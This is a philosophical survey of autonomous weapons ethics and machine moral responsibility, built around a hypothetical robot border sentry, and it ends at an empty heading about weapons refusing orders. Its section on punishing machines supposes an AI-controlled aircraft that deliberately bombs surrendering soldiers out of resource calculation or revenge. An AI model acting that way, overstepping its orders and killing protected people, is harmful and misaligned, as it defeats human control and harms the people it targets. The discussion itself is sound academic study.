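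The cases rely on a distinction Immanuel Kant drew in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A shopkeeper charges everyone the same fair price, even a child who would not notice being cheated, because a reputation for honesty is good for trade. He acts in accordance with duty but not from duty, and Kant held that his honesty therefore has no moral worth. The sentry has no motive of any kind, so it is further from moral worth than the shopkeeper.

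Purves and colleagues note that their objection fits a more recent account of moral worth by the philosopher Julia Markovits. In *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010), she argued that an act has moral worth if the person does it for the same reasons that make it right. This standard is less demanding than Kant's, because the person need not be thinking about duty. Huckleberry Finn believes it is wrong to help Jim escape from slavery, but he helps because Jim is his friend and a human being like himself. On an account like hers, the act can have moral worth even though Huck thinks he is doing wrong. Similarly, the guard who spares the man with the crutch does not need a theory of just war, as long as he spares him because the man is harmless.

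But the shopkeeper cheated nobody, and Kant did not say he should stop trading. If the sentry's shot lacks only moral worth, critics still have to explain why an army should not cause killings that lack it.

### Motives and permissibility

Many philosophers think a person's motives affect how we should judge the person but not what the person may do. In *Self-Defense* (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a pilot who has orders to bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and who asks whether he may do it. It would be very strange to tell him that the answer depends on what he intends when he drops the bombs. He needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war. If Thomson is right, the racist soldier is vile but acts permissibly. The sentry also acts permissibly, but it is not a person, so it has no character to condemn.

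Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, describes this as a disagreement between two traditions. One descends from Aquinas and judges a killing by the killer's intentions. The other judges it by whether the target has become liable to attack. The right-reasons objection depends at least partly on the first tradition. Under the second, the perfected sentry never acts impermissibly, because it fires only on people who are liable.

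Purves and colleagues use an example to show that motives can change the nature of an act. Giving Mary flowers to cheer her up is generous, but giving her the same flowers to make her boyfriend jealous is spiteful. The spiteful giver was still free to buy the flowers, so the example shows that a motive can make an act worse without making it impermissible. The philosopher Michael Slote takes a stronger view, on which an act is right only if it comes from a virtuous motive. His view would supply the link Purves and colleagues need between motive and permissibility, but it also implies that someone who pulls a child out of a river to get into the newspapers has not acted rightly.

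There is another explanation for the unease about the racist soldier. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon pointed out that motives help us predict what people will do. A man who kills out of hatred is likely to shoot prisoners as soon as his officers look away. The example stipulates that he won't, but people may still distrust him. This explanation does not apply to the perfected sentry, which by assumption never shoots a prisoner.

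Even so, the pilot asks whether he may perform an act, while the army has to choose whom or what to trust with other people's lives. A hospital choosing between two equally skilled surgeons, one of whom despises the patients, has a reason to prefer the other, although neither would do wrong by operating. Similarly, an army has some reason to prefer a guard who understands what he is doing to a sentry that does not. This is weaker than the claim that the sentry's killings are impermissible, but it is close to what Purves and colleagues finally concluded.

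### How much weight does the objection have?

They describe the objection as a pro tanto reason against using autonomous weapons in life-or-death decisions. It applies even to a flawless machine, but other considerations can outweigh it, such as the machine making far fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

Engineers could give a landmine enough sensors and software to explode under soldiers but not under farmers. Purves and colleagues accept that their objection would apply to this mine and not to an ordinary one, because only the improved mine would choose whom to kill. They still think it would protect civilians better than an ordinary mine, and that people should weigh this benefit against the objection. It is odd that a mine should gain a new moral fault by becoming safer for civilians, but this is tolerable if the fault is small compared with the benefit.

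*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that states must deploy autonomous weapons once these obey the laws of war as well as the average human-operated drone does, because the weapons would spare the state's own troops the risk of death and unnecessary moral and psychological risk. Purves and colleagues accept that a machine never suffers from having made a terrible choice, but they think the proper response is to recruit only soldiers who are reasonably capable of making such choices.

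They do not say how to weigh these things. Suppose the guards along a border kill ten civilians a year by mistake, and sentries would kill none. Saving those ten lives probably outweighs the objection. If the sentries would kill nine, it is much less clear that saving one life does. An army would have to decide how many deaths to accept so that the killing is done by people who can understand it, and that is as much a moral judgement as choosing the value of *r* for the sentry's threshold.

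### Driverless cars and the charge of a double standard

Like an autonomous weapon, a driverless car does not act for reasons, yet it may have to swerve towards one pedestrian or another if its brakes fail. Purves and colleagues wanted an argument against autonomous weapons that would not also condemn driverless cars, which many people expect to save lives. They point out that driverless cars have peaceful purposes and will rarely face lethal choices, whereas autonomous weapons are built to make such choices and will make them constantly. But they would not be greatly troubled if this distinction failed, because they think any machine that makes life-and-death decisions should meet a high bar, and that perhaps none can.

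Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that philosophers hold weapons to a standard they do not apply to cars. Because combatants are legitimate targets, Dombrovszki says we should count only accidental deaths of non-combatants when comparing how often the two machines make lethal decisions, and that the difference is then slight. The purpose of weapons in a just war is to protect innocent people and help restore peace. Dombrovszki also thinks the resemblance to the sociopath is deliberate, because armies want machines that follow directions precisely, and machines without a moral sense do so.

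The argument about frequency begs the question. Leaving legitimate targets out of the count makes sense only if it does not matter why the machine killed them, which Purves and colleagues deny. The fact that armies want the resemblance does not help either, since an army might want sociopaths for the same reason. The point about purposes is better, because a defensive weapon may have as good a purpose as a car. But the sentry's shot, unlike a car's journey, succeeds only by hitting someone.

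Dombrovszki's charge is stronger against other objections. People who oppose autonomous weapons because they could malfunction, or because hackers could hijack them, should worry about cars, which operate among civilians all day, for the same reasons.

Dombrovszki also doubts that ordinary soldiers need the right intention. Because soldiers act under a chain of command, it may be enough for commanders to give their orders with the right intention. Purves and colleagues had compared soldiers with police officers, whose motives for shooting matter to us even when they are on duty. The comparison is fair, but because soldiers and police officers both have motives, it leaves open whether a user's motives can count as the motives for an attack by a weapon that has none.

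### Could the officer's reasons be enough?

When a guard fires a rifle, we ask about the guard's reasons because the rifle has none. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, similarly argues that autonomous weapons carry out the targeting rules people gave them and do not "decide" anything, so whenever one kills, a human being has decided to kill. Purves and colleagues had earlier denied that such weapons are inert tools, because their purpose is to choose between targets and do everything a soldier would do.

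Leveringhaus distinguishes two choices that people in this dispute treat as one. The person who programs the weapon makes a macro-choice to attack enemy combatants. The weapon then makes a micro-choice to attack one combatant rather than another, and it may be impossible to find out why. Human reasons clearly lie behind the macro-choice, but it is harder to say whether they extend to the micro-choice.

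The answer depends on what justifies killing a soldier. If Walzer is right, it is enough that he is an enemy combatant. The officer who switches on the perfected sentry knows that it will fire only on enemy combatants, so this reason applies to everyone it shoots. If McMahan is right, the justification depends on how responsible each soldier is for a wrongful threat. The officer doesn't know that when switching on the machine, but the guard can't see it through his binoculars either. On both theories, the officer has roughly the same reasons for the killing as the guard, provided the sentry really is perfect. Whether the officer is also responsible for the death is a separate question.

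The officer does decide much earlier than the guard, which was Lieblich's complaint about programmers. An exceptionally good machine could stop for every change its makers thought of, but if the officer's own view of the war changed, the machine would carry on unless the officer switched it off.

### Do human soldiers act for the right reasons?

Heller also argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and controls his emotions. Decades of psychological research show that bias, exhaustion and negative emotions distort people's decisions, especially in dangerous and uncertain situations like combat. This matters to the right-reasons objection because many soldiers fire out of fear or habit, and some out of hatred. Skerker and colleagues concede that the objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons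 cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, concern about motives would be a reason to replace them with machines.

Fear and habit damage the objection less than hatred does. A guard who is afraid of an attacker is responding to the attack, which is part of what justifies shooting him. A guard who fires out of habit may be carrying out a decision he made carefully during training, and on Markovits's account he does not have to be thinking about the justification when he fires. Heller's evidence therefore supports the claim that soldiers make many mistakes better than the claim that they kill for the wrong reasons. The comparison between soldiers and machines depends partly on how many soldiers kill out of revenge or contempt, which is an empirical question.

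Schwarz and Renic (2025) criticise Heller's approach in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*. They think it matters that machines cannot understand the value of life or the horror of a violent death. They admit that "humanity is an endless disappointment in war", but suspect we will miss humanity when it is gone. Heller (2025) replies in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that they never explain why killers who understand the value of life would make war less violent. Heller judges weapons by their consequences. For Heller, an army may use an autonomous weapon in a particular kind of combat only if the weapon would obey the law at least as well as human soldiers, and the state must show that it would. If the weapon's errors killed fewer civilians than soldiers' errors do, Heller sees no moral argument against it.

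Sparrow (2016) argues in *Robots and respect* that the ordinary soldier's record is arguably the wrong standard. Someone who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse those deaths by pointing out that others usually kill three. We can reasonably expect soldiers not to attack civilians because they are able and free not to, even if they seldom meet this expectation. Sparrow's argument counts against real machines that are merely better than the average soldier, but the perfected sentry would meet even his standard.

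Heller disagrees with Purves and colleagues less in practice than their theories suggest. Both sides would reject sentries that killed many more civilians than guards, and both could accept sentries that killed far fewer. They would disagree if sentries and guards were about equally safe, because Heller would allow either, while Purves and colleagues would want the guard.

### Respect for the person attacked

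Christof Heyns, a former United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to use force, even if it is more accurate than a human. He wanted a human to decide afresh each time. On one reading, his objection is that the person killed was owed a human decision, even if the killing was lawful and the machine chose the right target.

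Sparrow uses Thomas Nagel's essay *War and Massacre* (1972) to try to explain what this is. Nagel argued that when we intentionally do something to people, even in war, we must direct it at them as persons. A guard who asks himself whether the figure might be a civilian acknowledges that the figure might have a right not to be shot, and so treats him as a person even if the guard then fires. When a robot sentry fires, nobody seems to relate to the victim in this way.

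Sparrow acknowledges that the argument treats the robot as the killer, when a robot that is not a moral agent is more naturally seen as the means by which an officer kills. The relation then holds between the officer and the victims. The officer does not know who they will be, but neither does an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. Skerker and colleagues add that only a robot that was a full moral agent could plausibly break the connection between officer and victim, and such a robot could itself respect the victim.

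Sparrow therefore turns to what people express by sending a robot to kill. Mutilating a soldier's corpse causes him no suffering, but most people regard it as a war crime because it shows contempt for his humanity. What counts as contempt depends partly on convention, and Sparrow cites a survey that found high levels of hostility to robots that are allowed to kill. He concludes that using such weapons is disrespectful and that this is enough to justify a treaty against them, though he admits that an argument from convention is weaker than critics might prefer. One weakness is that conventions change, so if people became used to sentries, as they did to long-range artillery, the disrespect might disappear even though the machines stayed the same.

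Skerker and colleagues are not persuaded either. They think we should examine public hostility to a weapon before treating it as proof that the weapon is evil in itself. Weapons that already have that reputation, such as poison gas and flamethrowers, cause gratuitous suffering, while a bullet from the sentry hurts no more than one from the guard. They also point out that a machine that never hit civilians would satisfy another of Nagel's demands, that armies aim at the enemy's military strength and not at the lives of its civilians.

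### The martial contract

Skerker and colleagues propose a "martial contract" between combatants in place of Sparrow's account. They start from the moral equality of soldiers, which Walzer defends, and ask how enemies could acquire equal permission to kill each other. They argue that people who join the armed forces give up their right not to be deliberately attacked and gain permission to attack enemy soldiers in return.

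However, soldiers give up this right only to attackers who can reason about moral considerations, including whether to use their permission to kill at all. These attackers must also understand that such considerations have authority because human life has value. Skerker and colleagues argue that machines cannot understand this, since they have no personal projects and no sense of their own mortality. A guard cannot transfer his permission to kill to the sentry, because it cannot hold duties or permissions. By deploying the sentry, the army breaks the contract and disrespects the enemy soldiers it targets.

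This explains why the victim would have a complaint better than the right-reasons objection does. The rifleman accepted the risk that a guard would shoot him, but not the risk that a machine would. This account also explains how the attack could still be wrong even if the sentry never misidentified anyone.

The account has difficulties, some of which Skerker and colleagues acknowledge. They model soldiers as volunteers and leave the more complicated argument about conscripts for elsewhere, although conscripts make up much of many armies. The account also depends on the moral equality of soldiers, so McMahan would reject it. Skerker and colleagues say they aim to explain why many people find machine killing grotesque, and that explanation can work even if moral equality is false, as long as those people believe in it. They take no position on whether the wrong outweighs the lives that machines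 might save.

It is also unclear why soldiers would agree to these terms. A rifleman might prefer facing a perfected robot sentry, which always recognises surrender, to facing a frightened human guard, who might not. The terms also seem to exclude sociopaths, who do not appreciate the value of life, so a sociopath who shot an enemy soldier would break the contract even if he obeyed every rule. Some people will accept that result, but others will take it as a sign that the contract's requirements for attackers are too strict.

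The idea of a transfer raises another problem. The guard uses his rifle to exercise his permission; he does not transfer the permission to it. Skerker and colleagues need the sentry to be more like a stand-in for the guard than like his rifle, but still unable to hold a permission. Sparrow faced a similar difficulty. The more the sentry resembles a tool, the easier it is to say that a human who can hold the permission is doing the killing.

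### Do shells and landmines fail the same test?

Artillery poses the same problem for these arguments about respect as it did for Article 36's charge that machines reduce people to data. Leveringhaus compares the sentry's micro-choice with a mortar shell that kills one man and misses another, perhaps for no reason anyone will ever know. The dead man was a combatant in the wrong place, and Leveringhaus thinks the same is true of someone an autonomous weapon happens to select. Leveringhaus concludes that either all these ways of killing threaten human dignity, which would support pacifism, or none of them does.

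Critics might answer that the mortar crew at least knows what it is to have a life to lose. Leveringhaus replies with the example of the NATO pilots who bombed Serbian forces from 15,000 feet during the war in Kosovo. They received coordinates, released their bombs and flew home, and it is hard to imagine that they were thinking mainly about the value of their victims' lives.

But distance does not always prevent people from understanding what they have done. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz recall Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who played a relatively minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima and later felt immense guilt over it. His guilt came too late to help anyone in the city, but it shows that a pilot who never sees his victims can take their deaths as a reason to regret what he did, which the sentry cannot do at any distance. The Kosovo pilots may therefore have been capable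 of more than Leveringhaus's description suggests.

Leveringhaus accepts a related difference between human and machine attacks. Even a pilot at 15,000 feet has to decide whether to press the button and can refuse, but nobody can reconsider the order once an unsupervised weapon is searching for targets. Like Shany and Shereshevsky, Leveringhaus considers this a real loss, but one that saving enough lives could justify.

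The reason for using a landmine is less likely to apply to its victim than the reason for using a shell or a perfected sentry. A soldier may have an excellent reason to bury a mine against enemy infantry, but that reason does not apply to the farmer who steps on it ten years later. An officer's reason for switching on the perfected sentry would apply to everyone it shot, for as long as the war lasted. Sparrow notes that people often feel uneasy about mines too, and that comparing them with autonomous weapons may make people more uncomfortable with mines rather than less worried about robots.

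## What must an agent be like to be morally responsible?

An enemy soldier drops his rifle, raises his hands and walks towards the border. A human guard and a robot sentry that detects only clothing both fire. If the guard's bullet kills the man, a court can try the guard and the man's family can resent him, but it would be odd to try or resent the sentry. Most people would blame a sociopathic soldier who shot a prisoner, even though he would not be acting for the right reasons, so the sentry's inability to act for the right reasons cannot fully explain the difference. Philosophers have proposed several conditions for moral responsibility, and a machine could meet some but not others.

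### Control and knowledge

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle held that people deserve praise and blame for what they do voluntarily. An action is voluntary if it originates in the person and the person knows the particular circumstances. A sailor blown off course by the wind does not act voluntarily, and neither does a man who sets off a catapult when he only meant to demonstrate it. Ignorance is no excuse if the person is to blame for it. Aristotle noted that some lawmakers doubled the penalty for drunk offenders because the offenders could have stayed sober. Similarly, a guard who mistakes a surrender for an attack may have an excuse if thick fog obscured his view, but not if he didn't bother to lift his binoculars.

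The shot originates in the sentry, in the sense that nobody else pulls the trigger. But even if the sentry's readings count as knowledge, it does not know that the man has surrendered. It has no means of finding out, so it cannot be guilty of failing to look. Engineers could add a surrender detector, which might give it as much control and information as the guard has. It would still lack choice, which Aristotle thought important and which he said takes deliberation. Children and animals, he wrote, also act voluntarily but do not *choose* their acts.

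### Responsiveness to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an act if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. The process must let them recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that other people can understand. It must also let them act on those reasons, but for this it is enough that in some possible situation the same process would have led them to act differently for a good reason. A guard who shoots prisoners out of spite might stop if his colonel were watching. He can therefore act on reasons, and is responsible for ignoring the moral reasons to spare the prisoners.

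Neither surrender nor a ceasefire would change whether the sentry shoots the man. But it may hold fire if he takes off his jacket, though he is no less dangerous without it. No sensible view of when to shoot would produce this pattern.

The perfected sentry, which recognises surrender and every other legal protection, does much better. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. Someone choosing a way home uses all three if they notice that the shorter path would injure a bystander, count this against taking it, and go the longer way. The perfected sentry detects surrender and holds its fire but, like the lock that opens only for the right key, it may not count what it detects as a reason. We would have better evidence that it does if it gave surrender sensible weight in situations its makers had not foreseen, such as when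 one man raises his hands while his companions keep firing from behind him.

### Endorsing one's own motives

Harry Frankfurt thought that people differ from other creatures in having desires about their own desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he described an addict who hates his craving and wants to act on a different desire. When he gives in, the craving moves him against his will. Another addict is glad of his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. Frankfurt held that this willing addict may be responsible for taking the drug even though he could not have stopped himself. He used the word "wanton" for a creature that follows its strongest desire and has no preference about which desire that is, and he counted animals and very young children as wantons.

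A guard who is ashamed of hating the enemy may fire the same shots as a guard who cultivates his hatred, but the second has made the motive his own. The sentry's program contains a rule about whom to fire on and nothing that evaluates the rule, so the sentry is a wanton at most. Engineers could add a program that checks the rule against a principle such as "spare the helpless", but the new principle would not obviously belong to the machine any more than the old rule did. Bellaby argues that a machine able to revise all its principles would need a standard for revising them, then another for revising that standard, without end. Critics have raised the same problem about Frankfurt's account of people, who can also ask whether they endorse their higher desires. People have to stop the regress somewhere, so it is not a reason to exclude machines in particular.

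### Answering to other people

If someone treads on my hand, it may hurt as much by accident as when done in contempt, but I will resent only the contempt. P. F. Strawson used this example in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). He thought holding people responsible consists largely in attitudes like resentment, gratitude and indignation, which respond to the good or ill will people show. A man who trod on my hand because somebody pushed him has an excuse, since he showed no ill will this time. A toddler is exempt, and people mostly take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards toddlers, thinking about how to manage or train them.

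The border sentry is exempt in this sense. If it kills a man who has surrendered, an officer may curse it, but nobody has to wonder whether it despised the man. The officer needs to switch it off and find out what is wrong with it.

David Shoemaker's *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015) separates three things people may mean by responsibility. An act is *attributable* to someone if it expresses that person's character. People are *answerable* for an act if they can say why they judged it worth doing. They are *accountable* for it if they are capable of regard for others, so that anger at their disregard makes sense. Someone can be responsible in one of these senses without being responsible in the others.

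The sentry cannot answer for what it does, though answerability might seem the easiest condition for a machine to meet. St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018), in *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, quote the philosopher Angela Smith's view that responsible agents are "open, in principle, to demands for justification". They allow that a robot equipped to explain its outputs might be able to justify its actions. But a log showing that the figure scored 0.93 against a threshold of 0.9 only explains why the gun fired. If the man's family ask why 0.9 was enough to kill someone with his hands up, their question is for whoever set the threshold. The sentry cannot even begin the exchange that *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) places before blame, in which people become open to blame only if they can neither justify nor excuse what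 they did.

St Amant and colleagues think a robot that could answer would still not be a moral agent, because it would not care. They imagine a man, John, who acts freely and knows right from wrong but cannot care about anything. We would worry about having John in society even if he had always been a model citizen. Reward and punishment might change his behaviour, but they would not matter to him.

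### What would a machine have to show?

Philosophers devised these conditions with people in mind. They disagree about which ones an artificial agent would have to meet, and so about what an inspector should look for in such an agent.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders gave the least demanding account in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). In their account, an agent is interactive (it and its surroundings affect each other), autonomous (it can change its own state without an outside stimulus) and adaptable (experience can change the rules it operates by). It is a *moral* agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm. An inspector could check these conditions by studying the machine's behaviour and records. The sentry is interactive, and it is autonomous if it starts sweeping the border on its own schedule. It is adaptable only if its classifier keeps learning after activation.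 If two sentries differed only in that one kept learning to recognise muddy jackets, only that one would be a moral agent, although neither would know anything about right and wrong.

Floridi and Sanders accept that such agents may have no minds, so they separate accountability from responsibility. A machine is accountable if it is the source of the harm, and people may then modify, disconnect or delete it. To be responsible, and so deserve blame, it would also need mental states. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) replies that people swat flies, and sees little value in saying that this holds flies responsible or that flies are moral agents. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, classifies the account as revisionist because it changes the definition of moral agency to accommodate computers, and asks what justifies the change. *A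 Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that holding machines accountable could be useful in practice because AI agents may come to act in the economy without an owner the authorities can find. This problem does not arise with the sentry, because it belongs to an army.

Deborah Johnson held that a moral agent must have intentions of its own. In *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006), she argued that a computer's behaviour expresses intentions, but that they come from its designers and users. An inspector would therefore have to find an aim in the robot sentry that did not come from them. This test is difficult to apply because people also get aims from others. The human guard got his aim of holding the border from his officers, but it is his own because he took it on and could give it up.

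*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) suggests signs of moral reasoning that would be easier to observe. The evidence would be stronger if a machine responded well to new kinds of case, developed principles that nobody had supplied, and behaved in ways that people could learn from. Good behaviour that comes from fixed rules is no evidence of moral reasoning, just as a chess program's success is no evidence that it thinks about chess if somebody worked out its moves beforehand.

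Kenneth Himma holds that moral agents must be able to choose freely and know right from wrong, and he argued in 2009 that these abilities require consciousness. St Amant and colleagues report that he relied on John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese uses a rulebook to answer questions in Chinese perfectly without understanding them. If correct answers do not prove understanding, then a machine's correct moral verdicts do not prove it either. But nobody can observe consciousness directly. People infer it in one another from behaviour and shared biology, whereas with a machine the only evidence is its behaviour and design.

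In *Moral Zombies* (2021), Carissa Véliz argues that moral agents must be sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure and pain. She compares algorithms to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly as people do but feel nothing. She thinks moral agents need some experience of pain, though not of every kind, to understand why causing it is wrong and to care about avoiding it. An inspector would therefore have to find out whether the machine can feel pain. A sensor that made the sentry pull its camera back from a fire would not be enough evidence, because a machine can detect damage without feeling it.

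Semler argues that moral agents need no feelings. People who have only felt sad do not know what depression is like, and nobody knows what suffering is like for an octopus, but people can still understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer. They know that animals in pain want the pain to stop, and a machine without feelings could know that too. Véliz could reply that everyone in these examples has felt *some* pain. Semler concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim is partly speculative. Semler's main aim is to shift the burden of proof. The argument at least shows that critics who object that a machine is not conscious must also explain what consciousness contributes that knowledge about pain does not.

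Semler's account also includes tests that an inspector could carry out. The machine should be able to distinguish moral rules from conventions, as people distinguish killing a prisoner from failing to salute. If it understands why killing a prisoner is wrong, it should be able to explain this in its own words, follow someone else's explanation, and extend the reasoning to a similar case, such as firing on the lifeboats of a sinking warship. The sentry could not attempt any of these tests. In a January 2025 thesis, Semler concluded that the AI systems of the time also fell well short, because they lacked the mental states that intentional action requires and had only minimal moral competence.

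Part of this dispute comes from the word "consciousness". According to Madva (2019) in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, the philosopher Neil Levy thinks responsibility requires *access* consciousness but not *phenomenal* consciousness, the felt quality of experience. In access consciousness, information is available to many mental systems, so that an agent can deliberate and act on it. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, go further and hold that consciousness is relevant to responsibility but not necessary for it. Access consciousness would be easier to check for in a machine than phenomenal consciousness, because engineers could trace whether the information that a man's hands are up reaches the parts of the system that plan, fire and keep records.

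All these accounts treat agency as something a machine has or lacks. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) instead describes it as a status that people grant within their shared practices. If that is right, one would have to look at how people treat the sentry to decide whether it is an agent, because examining its internal workings could never settle the question.

### Children, psychopaths, animals and companies

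Philosophers have written a lot about when people are responsible for what they do. Nailer (2022), in *Moral Agency*, points out that they have paid much less attention to which *kinds* of individual can be responsible. Borderline cases such as dogs and toddlers are useful for testing accounts of this, because most people have firmer opinions about them than about robots.

Suppose an army trains a dog to attack anyone in the enemy's uniform, and the dog mauls a man who is surrendering. The dog feels pain, wants things for itself, learns from experience and moves about as it likes. It satisfies Floridi and Sanders's conditions and has the sentience that Véliz requires, but hardly anyone today would call it a murderer. Medieval courts were more willing to blame animals, and The Gradient's essay on punishing robots mentions pigs executed for murder and a rooster condemned to death for laying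 an egg. *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War* (Zárdai, 2023) notes that people now do not hold even dolphins or chimpanzees responsible. Sentience and aims of one's own are therefore not enough for moral responsibility. Neither the dog nor the sentry understands that some attacks are wrong, and the sentry also lacks the dog's feelings.

Toddlers can act intentionally, but Semler denies that they are moral agents because they lack moral concepts. Slightly older children are harder to classify. When a five-year-old boy hits his sister, his parents tell him that it was wrong, but they don't blame him as they would an adult. Semler's thesis allows for such cases because it distinguishes beings that can act wrongly from beings that can be responsible for acting wrongly. A future sentry might become able to act wrongly without ever becoming responsible for it. The boy will probably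 become responsible as he grows up, partly because people reason with him as if he already understood a little more than he does.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers. Children make a wide range of decisions, and their commanders do not fully control them, but they cannot grasp the full moral significance of killing. Sparrow thinks advanced weapons could occupy the same middle ground, where they are too autonomous for people to be fairly held responsible for their actions but not autonomous enough to be responsible themselves. That would create a responsibility gap, in which someone ought to answer for a harm but nobody can fairly be held responsible. The sentry has not reached this middle ground, because it does what its makers built it to do and is far less independent than a child soldier.

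Psychopaths are a test case for whether a responsible agent has to feel concern for others. Many reason well about their own interests but are largely unmoved by other people's suffering. The psychologist James Blair reported in 1995 that psychopathic offenders were poor at distinguishing moral rules from conventions, which suggested that they lacked moral concepts as well as concern for others. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues used a different test and found that offenders with high psychopathy scores did about as well overall as other offenders. Semler considers two explanations of psychopaths' behaviour. They may understand morality and disregard it, in which case they are bad moral agents. Or they may fall short of moral agency because of wider problems in governing themselves rationally. Neither explanation makes empathy a requirement, so a machine's lack of empathy would not settle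 whether it was responsible.

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company that ran it. Some philosophers, including Philip Pettit, argue that a company can itself be responsible for such a disaster, because it can consider evidence, make decisions and change its policies in response to criticism. If they are right, a responsible agent does not need feelings of its own, since a company has none apart from those of its members. But Semler points out that a defender of the consciousness requirement can reply that a company gets its consciousness from the people in it. The sentry has no people in it, so companies are an uncertain precedent.

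### Does "it was programmed" excuse the sentry?

A guard on trial for shooting prisoners might say that a brutal father and years of propaganda had made him what he was. The court might reduce his sentence but probably would not acquit him. Being programmed seems to excuse the robot sentry completely, but it is not obvious why programming should excuse more than upbringing does, since the guard did not choose his genes, his parents or his country.

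An agent is not excused just because its behaviour had causes outside its control. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, observes that if responsibility required control over everything that formed one's character, nobody could be legally responsible for anything. Judges look for ordinary abilities that a person planning a murder has and a sleepwalker lacks. List sums these up in three conditions for free will: the agent acts on beliefs and goals, has alternative courses of action, and does what it does because of those beliefs and goals. List thinks a computer could meet all three. Its mechanical parts would not rule this out, since humans are made of mindless cells.

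Zárdai argues that a fully determined machine could be morally responsible even though its program left it unable to do anything else. The argument uses a version of a thought experiment by Frankfurt. Black intends to shoot Jones. Unknown to Black, scientists have put a chip in his brain that will make him shoot if he changes his mind. He does not change his mind, so the chip does nothing, and he shoots Jones. Black could not have done otherwise, but he is still responsible. List, unlike Frankfurt, thinks that free will requires the ability to do otherwise, but holds that people can have this ability, in the sense that matters for choice, even in a deterministic world.

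Philosophers disagree about whether deliberate design excuses an agent more than ordinary causes do. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom imagined neuroscientists who program a man called Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, which later leads him to commit a murder. Plum responds to reasons and endorses his motives, but many people hesitate to blame him. Pereboom could find no relevant difference between Plum and someone made equally selfish by genes and upbringing, and concluded that nobody deserves blame for anything. Some of his opponents reply that Plum is responsible if he has all the ordinary abilities, however strange his origins. Alfred Mele holds that implanted values can excuse a person if the implanting bypassed that person's capacity to assess values.

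Mele's condition fits the guard well. Propaganda influenced him, but he could compare it with the prisoners he met, listen to people who disagreed, and change his mind. The less opportunity he had to do this, the better his excuse. The sentry never had a capacity to assess values, so its makers had none to bypass. It is exempt because it lacks this capacity, so "it was programmed" is a misleading explanation. A machine that could examine its targeting rule, consider objections and reject the rule would lose this exemption, even if engineers had written every line of its code. It might have a different excuse if the army rewrote its code whenever it objected, as would a guard whose officers could reset his beliefs every morning.

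### Can anyone punish a machine?

Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it may want revenge for the destruction of other robots. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, which raises the question of whether a court could try the machine.

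Sparrow argues that if it is appropriate to blame someone, it is also appropriate to punish them, so punishing them must at least be conceivable. A guard who dies straight after shooting a prisoner meets this condition, because we can imagine punishing him. Sparrow doubts that docking an intelligent machine's wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks or destroying it would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that moved us as a person's suffering does. If we punished it for a bombing and later learned that another aircraft had dropped the bomb, we would have to feel that we had done the machine a serious wrong and owed it compensation, which nobody would feel about a robot whose gears were grinding for lack of oil.

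*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient, replies that a robot could deserve blame without being able to suffer. It proposes "machine guilt", an internal state that represents the robot as having done wrong, records how serious the wrong was, and causes the robot to revise how it evaluates possible actions. People blame wrongdoers partly to mark what they did as wrong and to get them to acknowledge it. A robot with machine guilt could acknowledge a wrong and tell people what it was changing, so blaming it would have a point. It would be responsible only within the kind of work it was trained for, such as telling combatants from civilians.

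The essay concedes that destroying such a robot might not strictly be punishment, since it would not harm the robot in the usual sense. But it argues that we accept the pain of human punishment because it deters people, teaches them or expresses condemnation, so it would be better if a robot could learn the lesson without pain. Anyone who still wanted the robot to suffer would have to ask whether that wish is a good reason to punish people.

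This is a good reply to the view that suffering is valuable in itself, but the dead soldiers' families may instead want the wrongdoer to understand what he did to them. Remorse hurts because it involves that understanding. The essay's machine guilt is closer to error correction. A spam filter also revises its classifications when a user marks a message as wrongly blocked, and labelling the error "serious" would not turn the revision into remorse. The essay admits that engineers could leave out the punishment and design robots to revise themselves as soon as people told them they had done wrong.

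Deciding which machine to punish is also a problem. St Amant and colleagues imagine confronting a robot about a bad act and being told that it is only an exact copy of the culprit, or that its software has since been updated. If one robot sentry shot a surrendering man, the army would sensibly correct every sentry running the same program. If correction were punishment, the army would be punishing hundreds of machines for something they had not done. Nobody would see the correction as unjust, which suggests that people think of it as repair.

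### A weapon that could refuse orders

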